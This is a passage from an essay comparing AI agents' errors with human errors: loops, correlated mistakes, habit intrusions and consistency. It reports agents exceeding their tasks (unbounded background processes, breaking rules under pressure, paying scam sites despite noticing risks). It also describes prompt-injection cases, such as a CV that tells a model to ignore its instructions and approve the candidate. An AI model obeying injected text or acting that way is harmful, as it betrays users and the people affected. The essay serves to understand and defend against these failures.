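People also repeat steps they have finished. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, someone returning from an interruption may underestimate how far they had got and repeat a step. Reason also describes perseveration, in which people inappropriately repeat something they did or said earlier. An agent that repeats one completed step looks much like a person doing so, and a list of finished steps might help both. Needless repetition and failure to recognise when to stop together make up about 28 per cent of MAST labels, although some of the labelled cases involve no error by an agent.

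Endless loops are harder to match with human errors. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied deployed agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord. The agents fell into conversational loops that used up resources. They also responded to harmless requests for short tasks by starting background processes with no stopping condition. A person may leave a tap running, but two people in a pointless exchange of messages will eventually lose interest and stop.

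Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied why models that reason at length before answering get stuck in loops. These models often looped at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most probable next word. The researchers identified two mechanisms in an artificial task on a graph. In the first, the step that made progress was hard to learn, while a step back to where the model had already been was easy, so the model gave relatively more probability to the easy step and looped. In the second, which occurred even without such a difficulty, the model's errors were correlated over time, so it kept choosing the same few actions.

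Neither mechanism involves an interruption or wandering attention. The remedies differ too. Raising the temperature reduced looping but left responses much longer than necessary, and Pipis and colleagues consider it a stopgap until training improves. This kind of failure may become less common, since larger models looped less. However, the experiments covered loops in written reasoning, and loops of tool calls or messages between agents could have other causes.

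### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applications, and one CV contains a hidden command for the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model was only supposed to read. It succeeds if the model follows them. A human recruiter who found the same command would probably reject the candidate.

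The CV example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He explains that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Database software can enforce such a boundary, so programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He doubts anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

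A con usually works by giving the victim a false belief about who is asking or why. Schneier on Security describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. He needed a long call to establish his authority. A bare command in a CV contains nothing to establish authority, so an agent that obeys it does so for a different reason than the victim of a con.

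The distinction is less clear for newer attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One email, disguised as a meeting follow-up, said the assistant had full authority to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

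*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how often these attacks succeed. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2 per cent (8,648) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so ordinary attacks should succeed less often. But most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it, so the rate excludes some attacks that did harm.

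People also fall for deceptive messages. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites studies in which about 9 to 20 per cent of people fell for simulated phishing emails. Its own email agents could fail more than 97 per cent of the time, but only under instructions the researchers optimised to make them fail. These figures can't show whether people or agents are easier to fool.

A closer comparison would test people and agents on the same deception. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only agents, but used scams designed for people. They rebuilt 363 scam websites so that a warning sign always appeared before the agent could pay or hand over data. Depending on the model, agents fell for 11 to 35 per cent of the scams. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97 per cent of the scams, including 95 per cent of those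 that had deceived them.

In 45 per cent of the successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One noted that a site was charging 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, and paid. Agents that went ahead despite expressing a concern usually cited the user's request. As with some of the agents that broke rules, this looks like a mistake about priorities. A one-sentence warning about scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it, and reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Such warnings are also a common defence for people. Wu and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

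The main remedy for injected instructions, limiting what the agent can do, is also used with people. OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can issue refunds only up to a cap, because some customers will lie. David C recommends similar limits, such as giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more access than the stranger has. He and OpenAI explain the problem differently but recommend much the same remedy, because such limits reduce the damage whatever caused the failure.

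### The same error in many copies

If an airline runs 500 copies of one model for customer support and that model misreads a new baggage rule, many of the copies may make the same mistake at once. Human support workers can share errors too, especially if they attended the same bad training course. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* notes that some situations keep producing the same error in different people. In one children's game, a series of questions with answers such as "oak", "joke" and "cloak" leads most people to call the white of an egg the yolk.

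There seem to be no direct counts of how often deployed copies of the same model make identical errors, but even different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

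Models may agree in some of these cases because certain wrong options are attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that raw agreement should be compared with how often models in general choose each wrong answer. People would presumably choose some of the same wrong options, so measuring how much of the agreement is specific to models would require testing both on the same questions.

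Models' forecasting errors appear to be more alike than people's, though the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about future events to three older models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which makes poor forecasters look alike. Two people who knew nothing about the subject and independently answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range also comes from a different study.

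The strongest reason to treat shared errors as a separate class is that a standard remedy for human error, a check by a colleague, works poorly against them. If a worker and an independent checker each get 10 per cent of cases wrong, both will be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. If the checker is wrong whenever the worker is, the figure stays at 10 per cent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote offers no way to identify which one. Copies of a single model should share even more errors than these different models did, apart from random variation between runs.

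A developer can correct every copy of an agent at once by changing the model or its instructions. An airline would have to retrain 500 people, and some of them might forget.

### Fatigue, stress and clumsy movement

Several common sources of human error have little or no counterpart in agents. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* lists fatigue, fear, heat and noise as conditions that make errors more likely, although none is necessary or sufficient for an error. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. They add that machines do not get tired or frustrated as people do.

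An agent's accuracy often falls over a long run, as a tired person's does, but the cause is not fatigue. In the running-total experiment described earlier, part of the decline came from the model's own earlier errors, which stayed in its context. A pause would not remove them. Starting a new context would, but it would also discard whatever the agent has learned about the task.

Pressure has mixed effects on agents. Deadlines and instructions to persist made some agents break more rules, as they might with people. But in *ScamWorld*, telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only 1 point. A deadline gives an agent extra text that competes with its other instructions, and the traces show no counterpart to fear or a racing heart.

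Clumsy movement is the human error least likely to have an agent counterpart, because agents have no hands to slip. This probably explains much of why people made more unintended inputs than agents did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Habits and probable outputs

Strong habit intrusions, like that of the bus driver in Wales, are more likely to be shared by humans and agents. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* explains nearly all human error by one principle, which Reason calls under-specification. When inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge leaves a mental process incomplete, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This is usually a good guess, but it fails when the situation requires something less common, such as a different route for a taller bus.

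Language models learn by predicting likely text, so we might expect them to fall back on likely answers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traced several of their limitations to this training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate on high-probability examples and tasks and needed less reasoning for them. In a simple case described by Schneier and Sanders, models guess a familiar place name such as "America" when the question is about somewhere more obscure.

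That work is now old, and the evidence on newer agents is less direct. In the field study of coding sessions, some agents added error checks out of habit when the developer had asked for a minimal script. The looping models that Pipis and colleagues studied also chose an easily learned action over the correct one, which was harder to learn, but an action can be easy to learn without being frequent.

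Habit intrusion probably has an agent counterpart, though the evidence is moderate. The errors look much alike in people and models, and at a general level they have the same cause, since both replace the required response with a more usual one. But a person's habits come from their own recent and frequent actions and take over when attention is elsewhere, while a model's defaults come mostly from other people's text, and it may follow them even when the instruction is in its context. The human remedy seems to work partly for models too. Reasoning reduced the effect in o1, much as paying attention helps people, and most of Meta's coding agents that had drifted from their instructions corrected themselves after a reminder.

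A test could use pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as saving a report as a PDF, which the agent normally does, or as plain text. More errors on the unusual version might only mean that it is harder, but if most of the extra errors were reports saved as PDFs, the agent would be falling back on its usual response.

### Whether agents' errors are less predictable

Schneier and Sanders argue more broadly that AI mistakes are unlike human ones. People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They also often recognize when they don't know enough, and say so. Schneier and Sanders say that AI errors come at seemingly random times and on any topic, and that a model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. They acknowledge some similarities. For example, small changes in wording sway both models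 and people answering opinion polls.

The claim about randomness needs dividing, because an error can be hard to predict in one run but common across many. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Suppose an agent tries to fix the same bug ten times, and its code passes a test eight times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance makes up four-fifths of the total error of 0.20. If the code passes twice, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is again 0.16, so variance makes up only a fifth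 of the total error.

In tests of several models from 2025, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The measure is biased towards this result in one respect, since rare errors always look mostly random. But success rates don't explain the pattern, because when Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same task into shorter and longer ones, the two groups did about equally well, yet errors in the longer attempts were more random. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were as random or more so.

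Rabanser and colleagues found similar inconsistency in models released up to mid-2026. They ran every task five times and gave each a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Average scores were low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

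So Schneier and Sanders are largely right about single runs, especially long ones, but less so about errors in general, because random errors would not lead so many models to the same wrong answers. A developer may be unable to predict whether the next run will fail, but can often find out which questions a model tends to get wrong. None of these studies compared agents' consistency with people's on the same tasks, so it isn't clear how much less predictable agents are.

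The claim about confidence is now partly out of date. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Telling individual successes from failures is harder. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence every time and succeeds 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tasks it got wrong. Agents had generally become better at making this distinction on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A further problem is that many agents in *ScamWorld* expressed a doubt and then ignored it.

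Schneier and Sanders suggest reducing a model's errors by asking it the same question many times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. Few people would tolerate being questioned like this. Hägele and colleagues tested a version of the method by averaging repeated answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to about a tenth but doesn't reduce bias, meaning mistakes the model makes every time. The method also suits questions better than actions, since ten attempts at issuing a refund could pay the customer ten times.
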